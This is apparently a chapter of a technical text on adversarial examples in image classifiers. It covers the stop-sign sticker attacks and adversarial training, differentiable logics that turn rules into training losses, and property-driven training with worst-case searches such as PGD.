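The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why the weights point in directions that look meaningless to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these directions often carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from the image and shifted to have a mean of zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the network also learns useful features that are not robust.

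To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see that the pictures were mislabelled. A new network trained on them still scored well on ordinary test images with the correct labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class in real photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many such patterns may be small parts of things people notice, such as a dog's nose.

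The theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained more copies of each network from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changed the copies' outputs, they concluded that the attack had used a pattern in the data. If the image fooled only the original network, they called the error a bug. Slightly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the image restored the correct label for 86% of images built to fool only the original, but for under 5% of those from an ordinary PGD attack. Attacks limited to very small changes often relied on bugs, while those allowed larger changes mostly used patterns in the data.

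Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. Ordinary training on the cleaned images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The cleaned images still contained fragile patterns.

### Stickers on a stop sign

All these attacks edit a digital image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign, which a camera sees from changing distances and angles. They searched for one pattern of black and white stickers that fooled the classifier on average over many photographs and simulated views of the sign. The search penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce, and a mask confined the stickers to graffiti-like shapes on the sign.

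A classifier for American road signs labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken by a car driving towards it. Its confidence in the laboratory photographs ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, so not all of these errors were confident. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, gave the intended wrong label from 12 of the 15 positions, with confidence as high as 0.99.

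The researchers had cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With random crops, the stickers produced the intended label in about 70% of cases for the first classifier and 60% for the second. A car must also find the sign before classifying it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group soon showed that these stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time. However, Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack fooled a detector.

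### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident even on familiar inputs. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled examples held out from training. With T = 2, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.867 to 0.665. Scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs or correct any wrong answers.

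Calibration is measured as an average over inputs like those used to choose T, so it does not guarantee accurate confidence on other inputs. Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling cannot remove high confidence far from the data. Dividing the logits by 2 halves the top label's lead, but an input twice as far out restores it. If an unfamiliar input produces logits of 40, 20 and 0, the confidence after this scaling is still 0.99995.

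### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does change the answers. It replaces the usual loss with the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise the average of max over δ of loss(x + δ, y), with δ within the budget

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to approximate the maximum. Adversarial training reduced error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected, because random changes tend to cancel out. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

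Attacks have become much stronger since then. Defences are now usually compared on RobustBench, a public ranking that runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Initial Query* reproduces the ranking for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. The top entry is a 2023 defence with 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. *Auto-ART* (2026) still uses a model with 70.69% robust accuracy as its example of the state of the art. The best published result is therefore at least 71%, on small photographs in only ten classes.

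Most networks lose clean accuracy when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and robust accuracies of 27% to 64% at the same CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. The loss is still substantial when both models have the same architecture. Some robust models matched the ordinary reference, but only on CIFAR-10 with a small L2 budget.

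Adversarial training is also much less effective at larger budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), PGD training gave a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last of which is close to guessing. A different type of attack may fall outside the budget. For example, a black sticker on a red sign changes some pixels by most of their range and leaves the rest unchanged, which training against changes of 3% per pixel doesn't cover. *Auto-ART* reports that testing models under several distance measures reveals failures that are missed when using only one.

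### Errors that contradict other observations

Neither remedy uses the fact that a confident error often conflicts with something else the system can observe. The stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment stayed on the surface of the stop sign, so its outline remained octagonal, whereas American speed-limit signs are rectangular. A system that also recognised the outline could have flagged "Speed Limit 45" as suspect without any training on adversarial stickers. A rule about the number of parts, such as a fox having two ears, could expose some of the unrecognisable images in the same way. A road map that records a stop at the junction would be even better evidence, because no change to the pixels can alter it.

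Evidence from the same image is weaker because the linear arithmetic applies to an octagon detector as much as to a sign classifier, and an adaptive attack can target both. The robustness a constraint adds therefore depends on how much harder it is to change both observations consistently than to change one.

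## Turning rules into a training loss

For a rule to correct a network during training, the engineer has to turn it into a number that gradient descent can reduce. Over a whole dataset, the weighted sum of task loss and penalty introduced earlier becomes:

minimise: average of task loss(f(x), y) + λ · average of rule loss(f(x))

Only the first average needs labelled examples. Dash and colleagues list changes to the loss as suitable for every type of network, whereas changes to the inputs or the model vary by type.

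A rule is either true or false, but a network outputs probabilities, so the rule can't be used directly as a training loss. A differentiable logic translates the rule into a function with usable gradients. Researchers have proposed many such logics, which can correct the same violation in very different ways.

### Translating "if A, then B"

Let a be the network's probability for A and b its probability for B. In the octagon rule, A is "stop" and B is "octagon". Fuzzy logic treats a and b as degrees of truth. It replaces "not A" with 1 − a and "and" with a t-norm, which also determines "or". The rule "if A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", and the penalty is 1 minus its truth value.

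| Logic | A and B | A or B | If A, then B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | a(1 − b) |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | min(a, 1 − b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) | max(a − b, 0) |

The first row uses the Reichenbach implication. The Łukasiewicz penalty is the amount by which p(stop) exceeds p(octagon), the same penalty as in the first section.

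The names are not fully standard. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) defines the Gödel implication as max(1 − a, b). *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) uses the older fuzzy-logic definition, which is 1 if a ≤ b and b otherwise. With this definition, a violation never produces a gradient on A.

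DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from comparisons between numbers. Its loss is 0 when a formula is true and grows with the size of the violation. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the rules of translation, where L is the loss of a formula:

L(x ≤ y) = max(x − y, 0)

L(P and Q) = L(P) + L(Q)

L(P or Q) = L(P) · L(Q)

DL2 represents truth as 0 and falsehood as any value above 0, so no simple operation can swap the two. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) gives this as the reason DL2 has no negation operator. DL2 instead moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, which it can replace with its opposite.

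An engineer can write the octagon rule in DL2 as "p(stop) ≤ 0 or p(octagon) ≥ 1", which gives the product penalty, or as "p(stop) ≤ p(octagon)", which gives the Łukasiewicz penalty. DL2 can also compare logits or sums of probabilities. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes a DL2 constraint on the total probability of the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. A network trained with this constraint should be more likely to mistake a man for a boy than for a bicycle.

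Semantic loss, from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treats the outputs as independent probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. To compute it, one adds up the probabilities of all combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule. Three combinations satisfy "if A, then B":

(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + ab = 1 − a(1 − b)

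For this rule, semantic loss is therefore the negative logarithm of product logic's truth value. The two differ when a formula contains the same output more than once. Product logic gives "A and A" a truth value of a², while the probability is a. Semantic loss depends only on which combinations satisfy a rule, so rewriting the rule in an equivalent form does not change the loss.

A loss based on a rule can also train the network on unlabelled data. Suppose a picture has exactly one of three labels, and the network gives them independent probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability that exactly one is true is 0.514, and the loss is 0.67. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss is only 0.04. Training therefore pushes the network to give one label a high probability and the others low ones on every unlabelled picture, though the rule does not determine which label that is. In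 2017, adding this loss brought standard networks close to the best results of the time on three image datasets with few labels.

Semantic loss takes a lot of computation. With n outputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so implementations first compile the rule into a compact circuit, but compiling can itself be very slow for large sets of rules. Even when He et al. compiled each rule separately to save time, semantic loss took about three times as long as their own fuzzy loss.

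### One confident violation

Suppose that the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 and "octagon" a probability of 0.01. The logits are 4.6 and −4.6, and the rule is about as false as it can be. The product penalty is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98 out of a possible 1. The chain rule gives its gradient on A's logit:

(1 − b) · a(1 − a) = 0.99 × 0.0099 = 0.0098

The gradient on B's logit has the same size and the opposite sign. The other translations compare as follows:

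| Rule loss | Value | Gradient on A's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| Gödel, with max(1 − a, b) | 0.99 | 0.0099 at most |
| Łukasiewicz, or DL2 on probabilities | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Semantic loss | 3.92 | 0.49 |
| DL2 on logits | 9.19 | 1 |

The first three penalties are close to their maximum, but their gradients are close to zero because the sigmoid is flat where the network is confident. A rule added to correct a confident error can therefore do little to correct it. If gradient descent acted directly on the two logits with a step size of 1, the semantic loss would bring "stop" below 0.5 and "octagon" above 0.5 in 13 steps, while the product penalty would need more than 100.

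The logarithm in the semantic loss cancels the small slope of the sigmoid where it flattens, as it did for cross-entropy in the earlier three-loss comparison. Taking the negative logarithm of the Łukasiewicz truth value works just as well here and gives a gradient of 0.50. The default loss in He et al., 1 − log(s + 1), where s is the rule's truth value, does not have this effect because its slope stays moderate as s approaches 0. With a base-2 logarithm, which makes the loss zero when the rule holds, the gradient in this example is only 0.014.

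None of these losses identifies which of the two outputs is wrong. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) proves that implications of the form "not A, or B" have equal derivatives for lowering a and raising b whenever b = 1 − a, as it is here. Training on the rule alone would therefore lead the network to classify the sign as octagonal but not a stop sign. This satisfies the rule, but the shape is wrong if the photograph shows a round speed-limit sign, and the sign type is wrong if it shows a stop sign. Labels or other rules are needed to determine which output to correct.

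### Single terms, flat regions and long conjunctions

In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compare many fuzzy operators by their derivatives and show that the choice of operator determines which inferences training carries out. With the Reichenbach implication, for example, the derivative with respect to b is a, so training raises b in proportion to how probable A is. This resembles the classical inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". The derivative for lowering a is 1 − b, which resembles the inference from "not B" to "not A".

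Operators built on the Gödel t-norm have a nonzero derivative for at most one input. If ten conditions must all hold, and one has a truth value of 0.1 while the other nine have 0.2, training corrects only the lowest one until it reaches 0.2, which is inefficient. The drastic product, an extreme t-norm, is worse because its derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

Łukasiewicz logic has the opposite fault in long conjunctions. The truth value of ten conditions joined by "and" is their sum minus 9, or 0 if that is negative. If every condition has a truth value of 0.85, the sum is 8.5, so the conjunction counts as completely false and its gradient is zero. The rule has no effect on training until the average exceeds 0.9. Long disjunctions lose their gradient when they count as completely true, as He and colleagues point out. Ten alternatives with a truth value of 0.1 each add up to 1, so "at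 least one of them" counts as completely true. If they were independent events with a probability of 0.1 each, the probability of at least one would be 65%.

In product logic, long conjunctions shrink in the same way as gradients in deep networks. Ten conditions at 0.5 have a joint truth value of about 0.001, and the gradient on each logit is 0.0005. Once again a logarithm helps, because it turns the product into a sum:

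−ln(a₁ · a₂ · … · a₁₀) = −ln a₁ − ln a₂ − … − ln a₁₀

Each condition then has its own cross-entropy term, with a gradient of −0.5 on its logit regardless of the other nine conditions. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a later account of the same research, calls this log-product the most effective way to combine many rules or examples. For single rules, it favours the Reichenbach implication and the product version of "or". It found that many operators, including some of the most popular, are highly unsuitable for learning, and that the best results required mixing operators from different t-norms. Such a mixture no longer satisfies some of the laws that connect "and", "or" and "not" within one logic.

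### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

The rule "If it is a stop sign, it is octagonal" is true of every picture that does not show a stop sign, so a network can satisfy it on every picture by never predicting "stop". He et al. call the tendency to satisfy rules this way implication bias. They define a loss as having this bias if its gradient can still push the premise's probability down when it is already low. They show that the Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications have the bias in the forms given in the table of translations.

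Pushing the premise down can be right, since a clearly round sign is not a stop sign. It becomes a problem when the rule is irrelevant to many of the examples. For a picture of a lorry, the network might give both "stop" and "octagon" a probability of 0.1. The product penalty is only 0.09, but its gradient on the "stop" logit is 0.081, about eight times the gradient from the confident violation. The gradient on the "octagon" logit is only −0.009. If most pictures show no stop sign, their combined gradients suppress "stop".

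He and colleagues showed this with objects in four colours and four shapes, where every blue object is a circle and every circle is blue. The network had labels for shape but none for colour, and it started out predicting the colours correctly. After training with one Reichenbach rule connecting blue and circle, it stopped predicting blue. In one version of the experiment it also got shapes wrong, even though the training data included the correct shape labels.

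Their remedy, the reduced implication-bias loss, gives less weight to examples with a small rule loss. One version ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold. Another squares the loss ℓ, which changes the gradient from ∇ℓ to 2ℓ∇ℓ. Squaring the product penalty reduces the lorry's gradient from 0.081 to 0.015 and raises the confident violation's gradient from 0.0098 to 0.019. The violation now has the larger gradient, though it is still small.

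The researchers tested the thresholded loss on sums made of pictures, such as 5 + 2 = 07, in which each class of CIFAR-10 photograph stood for a digit. One hundred rules described the possible sums. With one labelled photograph per class, the network recognised 19% of the photographs when trained with an ordinary fuzzy loss, 68% with semantic loss and 86% with the thresholded loss. The thresholded loss also held up better as the researchers cut the number of rules to 40.

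The gain nearly disappeared on a second task, which used rules of the form "a shark is a fish" to classify CIFAR-100 photographs. With ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 44.5% with the fuzzy loss, 43.1% with semantic loss and 45.6% with the thresholded loss. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules. A sum determines the missing digit exactly, but knowing that a photograph shows a fish does not identify the species, and a better loss cannot supply that missing information.

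Making every rule work in both directions would block the shortcut by penalizing the network for denying A whenever B is true, but the reversed rules are partly false when the set of rules is incomplete. In a hierarchy that lists cats but no dogs, for instance, the reversed rule would make every animal a cat. He and colleagues tried a version of this approach, which treats the listed causes of a conclusion as the only ones. Accuracy therefore dropped as the set of rules became less complete.

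### Why no differentiable logic has every desired property

The faults of the fuzzy operators suggest three requirements for a better "and", written here as ∘. Repeating a condition should not change the result (x ∘ x = x), and neither should the way conditions are grouped. Making any one condition truer should also make the conjunction truer, so that every condition always has a gradient. Varnai and Dimarogonas named this last property shadow-lifting, and in 2020 they proved that no operation on real numbers has all three properties.

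A short argument shows the conflict. If grouping does not matter and repetition has no effect, then

x ∘ (x ∘ y) = (x ∘ x) ∘ y = x ∘ y

So x ∘ y and y give the same result when used as the second operand. If the operation always increases with its second operand, then x ∘ y = y. The same argument for the first operand gives x ∘ y = x, so x and y must be equal.

Every differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one of these properties. Gödel logic keeps the first two but loses gradients. In product logic, repeating a condition lowers the truth value. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a conjunction for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a logic for signals that change over time, and accepted that its result depends on how the conditions are grouped.

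*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common language for comparing such logics. In February 2026, Affeldt and colleagues published a formalization of DL2, STL and the four main fuzzy logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They used dependent types so that each formula carries a record of the connectives its logic defines. Rocq then rejects an ill-formed formula, such as one that applies "not" to a compound statement in DL2, before anyone can build a loss from it.

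They proved which of the logics have the algebraic structure traditional in fuzzy logic, which have shadow-lifting, and which have sound rules of proof. Only product logic and DL2 have all three. STL gains the algebraic structure as its conjunction approaches a plain minimum, but it loses shadow-lifting in the same limit. They also found errors in earlier papers. Ślusarz and colleagues had scaled some comparisons incorrectly, so their values could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the published proof of STL's shadow-lifting had left out several cases.

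These proofs make it safer to generate a loss automatically from a written rule, but they do not show that a network will learn from that loss. Product logic has shadow-lifting, yet its gradient in the confident violation is only 0.0098. Shadow-lifting only requires a positive derivative with respect to the truth values, and the sigmoid that produces those values removes most of the gradient.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

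In May 2026, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, proposed a logic that avoids the sigmoid. Its values run from minus infinity for completely true to plus infinity for completely false, and a rule counts as satisfied if its value is 0 or less. For values x and y, the connectives are:

not x: −x

if x, then y: y − x

x and y: (1/p) · ln(exp(px) + exp(py))

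x or y: −(1/p) · ln(exp(−px) + exp(−py))

The hardness p controls how closely "and" approximates the larger value and "or" the smaller one. If the value of a statement is minus its logit, the value of the octagon rule is the "stop" logit minus the "octagon" logit. In the confident violation, this difference is 9.19, and its gradient on the "stop" logit is 1. DL2 gives the same result when applied to logits, but its loss stops at 0 once the rule holds, whereas in Quantitative Linear Logic the value continues below 0 and the gradient remains.

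For a conjunction, the gradient is divided between the conditions according to how badly each is violated. If two conditions have values of 3 and 1, they get shares of 0.88 and 0.12 at p = 1, and 0.982 and 0.018 at p = 2. Every condition gets a nonzero share. The tradeoff, as the impossibility result requires, is that "x and x" does not equal x. It exceeds x by (ln 2)/p, which does not depend on x and shrinks as p grows.

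The researchers trained small networks on three image datasets, searching for violations near each training image. They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a rule holds for every permitted change to an image. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the verifier succeeded, averaged over five training runs. The adjustable parameters of STL and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) were both set to 5.

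| Rule | Data only | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing outscores footwear, and vice versa (Fashion-MNIST) | 19.0% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| The correct digit's logit stays above a threshold (MNIST) | 2.0% | 24.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| The correct digit keeps the highest logit (MNIST) | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Never both of two opposite faces of a die | 12.4% | 13.5% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
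| Exactly one of two opposite faces of a die | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

The new logic, QLL, clearly helped on the clothing rule, though clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.2%. STL matched it on the threshold rule and did slightly better on one of the dice rules, although QLL at its best setting matched STL there. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the 46.0% result and 10 for the 14.7% result. On the last rule, DL2 and all the fuzzy logics did worse than training on data alone.

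The threshold rule is the most informative because it contains no "and" or "or", and because DL2, STL and QLL translate comparisons in nearly the same way. The main difference is that DL2's gradient vanishes once the rule holds. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that this, together with a range of values that matches cross-entropy better, explains DL2's lower score. On the other rules, they could not separate the effect of the range of values from that of the softened connectives. They also have no bound connecting a low rule loss to a successful proof, and they describe their experiments as demonstrations on small models.

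### Choosing the weight of the rule

A rule and a correct label can conflict during training even though both are true. Suppose that the sign with probabilities of 0.99 for "stop" and 0.01 for "octagon" really is a stop sign and has that label. Cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.01 on the "stop" logit, since the prediction is already good. Semantic loss with λ = 1 adds 0.49 in the other direction, so training at first lowers a correct answer. If the octagon output never improved, the two terms would balance at

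a(1 − b) = 1 / (1 + λ)

which puts "stop" at 0.51 for λ = 1 and at 0.92 for λ = 0.1. Normally the rule also raises "octagon", and the conflict fades as it does. With the product penalty and λ = 1, the label's gradient is always the larger of the two, and "stop" never drops. The same λ can therefore mean very different things under different translations.

In practice, engineers tune λ for each task. He and colleagues set it to 0.7 for the picture sums and 0.002 for the CIFAR-100 hierarchy. For semantic loss they tried six values between 0.001 and 0.5. To compare logics fairly without such tuning, Flinkow and colleagues recomputed λ during training from the lengths of the two gradients:

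λ = 0.5 · ‖∇ task loss‖ / ‖∇ rule loss‖

If the task gradient has length 2 and the rule gradient has length 0.01, λ becomes 100. This keeps one term from dominating the other, but it cannot fix a flat penalty, because λ multiplies every example's gradient by the same factor. A weight of 50 would raise the product penalty's gradient on the confident violation from 0.0098 to 0.49, which matches the gradient of semantic loss, but it would also raise the irrelevant lorry's gradient from 0.081 to about 4.

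Physics-informed neural networks have made the balance between loss terms a research subject of its own. Such a network represents an unknown physical quantity, and its rule is a differential equation. A car sliding on a level road, for example, loses speed at the rate μg. A network v(t) for its speed could have the loss

(v(0) − v₀)² + λ · average over times t of (dv/dt + μg)²

where v₀ is the known starting speed. The second term is zero for any straight line with slope −μg, whatever its starting speed. If that term dominates, the network can obey the physics perfectly and predict the wrong speed at every moment.

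Derivatives make such dominance likely. If the network's output contains a small ripple e · sin(kt), the ripple's slope can reach k · e. With k = 10, the squared error in the equation is up to 100 times the squared error in the speed. In an equation with second derivatives, the ratio is up to 10,000.

*Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, Teng and Perdikaris, 2020) identified imbalanced gradients among the loss terms as one reason these networks often fail. The paper's method recalculates each loss term's weight during training from gradient statistics, so that terms with small gradients still influence training. This weighting and a new network architecture together made predictions 50 to 100 times more accurate on a range of physics problems.

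Weighting a loss term changes the length of its gradient but not its direction. In *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that the gradients of the equation and boundary-condition terms often point in opposing directions and trap the network in poor solutions. Adaptive weights, they report, do not fundamentally fix this. They rewrite the loss terms that constrain the predicted quantity itself, such as its boundary values, so that the gradients of these terms conflict less with those of the equation. In their experiments, this made training more stable and efficient on complex problems.

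### Between the training points

The rule loss is an average over a finite set of inputs, however well an engineer chooses the logic and the weight. If the loss reaches zero, the network satisfies the rule on those inputs but may still break it on a new photograph, just as a network can fit every training label and misclassify new images. Engineers can easily add unlabelled photographs to the set, and they can search near each training image for the inputs where the rule is most likely to fail, but neither method covers every possible input.

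The clothing and footwear experiment shows how large these gaps can be. Flinkow and colleagues tested the networks trained with DL2 by using DL2's loss to search for alterations of each test image that would break the rule. They found no violation for 99.8% of the images. The verifier, which covers every permitted alteration, proved the rule for only 31.0% of the images it checked, found that a violation existed for 32.4%, and ran out of time on 36.6%.

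DL2's loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so an attack that starts there has no gradient to follow, which helps explain the discrepancy. When the researchers attacked the same networks with the loss from Quantitative Linear Logic, they found that 38.2% of the test images had a nearby input that violated the rule. Even a successful proof covers only the permitted alterations of one image, so an engineer who wants to guarantee the rule for every possible input has to build it into the network.

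## Training against the worst violation of a rule

Property-driven training applies a rule to whole regions of inputs, including the points between training examples. The engineer specifies a region and a rule for the outputs. Each training step searches the region for the input that breaks the rule most, then changes the weights to reduce that violation.

The rule has the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where P describes the region and Q the permitted outputs. If R is the set of inputs that satisfy P, training has two levels:

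minimise the average of [ task loss(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in R of rule loss(f(x′)) ]

The rule loss still comes from a differentiable logic such as DL2. R can be the same for every training example or depend on x, for instance when it contains all images within ε of a training image.

Suppose a model predicts braking distance in metres from speed in km/h as d = w · v, with w = 0.4. An engineer knows that on a dry, level road a car braking from 30 km/h or less stops within 10 metres. The rule therefore applies to the region 0 ≤ v ≤ 30, and its loss is max(d − 10, 0). At 20 km/h the model predicts 8 metres, so the loss is zero and the rule has no effect on training. At 30 km/h it predicts 12 metres and the loss is 2. The gradient with respect to w is 30, so one gradient step of size 0.001 lowers w to 0.37 and the prediction to 11.1 metres. Two more steps lower the prediction to 9.3 metres.

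The search must first find 30 km/h. Starting above 25 km/h, it follows the gradient there, but below 25 km/h the loss is flat and the search doesn't move. Practical searches therefore start from several random points. With 30 starts, the chance that all of them fall below 25 km/h is about 0.4%. Violations of a rule about images can occupy a far smaller part of the region, so random starts are more likely to miss them.

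One iteration of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples and determine the region for each.
2. Pick a random starting point x′ in the region.
3. With the weights fixed, move x′ a small step in the direction that raises the rule loss. If it leaves the region, return it to the nearest point inside. Repeat this a set number of times.
4. Do the same from other starting points and keep the x′ with the highest rule loss.
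5. Compute the task loss at the original example and the rule loss at x′, then update the weights using the gradient of their weighted sum.

Steps 2 to 4 are a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on the rule instead of the label. The attack may miss the worst violation, and the update then corrects a smaller one or none.

### Several meanings of "robust"

Ordinary adversarial training is a special case. Let R contain every image within ε of x, and let the rule be "the label of x′ is y". The network's own truth value for that statement is p(y), so its negative logarithm, cross-entropy, can serve as the rule loss. Without the separate task loss, the objective is then the formula for adversarial training. Other rules about the same region also go by the name of robustness:

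| Property | What must hold for every x′ within ε of x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label keeps the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's score stays above a fixed threshold |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

The last two limit how far or how fast the outputs may change, whatever the correct label is. Marco Casadio and colleagues showed in 2022 that training for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another, and Flinkow and colleagues build on that result. For example, suppose a classifier with two labels gives "stop" a probability of 0.99, and the worst permitted change lowers it to 0.60. The predicted label stays the same, but the output has moved by 0.39, which violates standard robustness for δ = 0.05. If the probability instead falls from 0.51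 to 0.49, the output has moved by only 0.02, which is within the limit, but the predicted label has changed.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness whenever L · ε is at most δ. The converse is false, because an output that changes by 0.04 when the input changes by 0.001 stays within δ = 0.05 but violates Lipschitz robustness for any L below 40. Neither property requires correct answers. A network that returns the same probabilities for every image satisfies both, so the task loss has to prevent this outcome.

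### A general framework

Adversarial training usually limits the change to every input value by the same ε. This suits pixels, but a controller might take one reading in metres and another in radians. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow and colleagues instead use boxes, which have a separate lower and upper bound for each input. Engineers can combine conditions on the inputs with "and", "or" and "not". The search for the worst violation stays simple because a point can be returned to a box by moving each out-of-bounds value to its nearest limit.

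Their example of a box that doesn't depend on the training data comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One rule applies whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the highest score marks the worst option. The rule requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score, which makes it an "or" constraint on the outputs, met when at least one of the other four scores is higher.

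The engineer writes the rule once and can then choose between DL2, several fuzzy logics and Signal Temporal Logic. The software balances the two losses automatically and uses a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The published tests cover DL2 and the fuzzy logics.

For the MNIST handwritten digits, the rule was standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The researchers measured how often the rule held at a random point near each test image, and how often at the point a PGD attack found.

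| Measure | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 86.3% |
| Rule holds at random points | 85.6% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Rule holds under attack | 0.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Tests on random points would have suggested that the data-only network mostly obeyed the rule. DL2 gave the same protection under attack as fuzzy logic but lost much less accuracy. The figures slightly overstate performance because each column shows the best of the last ten passes over the data, chosen using these same test results.

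The other test was a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The controller takes six readings of speed, angle and position and returns a position for the drone's centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Shifting the centre of mass pitches the drone up or down, and the aim is to descend in a straight line. Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for each of four rules. The table gives root mean squared error as a multiple of the data-only network's.

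| Rule | Holds under attack: data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | Error: DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line, pitch down | 34% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle, keep the output moderate | 0% | 95% | 83–86% | 2.9 | 3.0–3.1 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 0% | 95% | 92% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Close to the line, Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3 | 0% | 72% | 94% | 5.1 | 6.0 |

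Every trained network satisfied its rule at all the random points tested, so only the attack showed a difference between the logics. The original percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they come from just 64 test points. If so, the gap between 95% and 92% is two test points.

Part of the increase in error may come from the boxes. Whether the drone is "far above the line" depends on both its height and its horizontal position, but a box needs constant bounds, so the researchers set the height limit from the horizontal position of the training example. As they define it, the box doesn't restrict the horizontal position of x′, so it also contains states far below the line, where "pitch down" is the wrong response. A tighter shape would avoid this but require more computation. The third rule also seems to contain a misprint, because its "moving fast" condition requires a forward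 speed of at most −0.3 m/s, while the stated range is 0.97 to 3.49.

The search takes a lot of computation. For MNIST, it used 20 steps from each of 30 starting points, or 600 gradient computations per image. For the drone, it used 50 steps from each of 80 starting points, or 4,000 gradient computations. The experiments took nearly 27 hours in total on data-centre processors, though the drone controller has only 96 hidden units.

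### Attacks on rules about concepts

All the rules so far refer to outputs that the network already has. A road-sign classifier has an output for "stop sign" but usually none for "red" or "octagonal". *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposed reading such concepts from the network's hidden layers. The engineer leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from a layer's activations. This needs relatively few labelled examples. A fuzzy logic then combines the probes' outputs with the network's ordinary outputs into a truth value for the rule, and PGD changes the image to lower that value.

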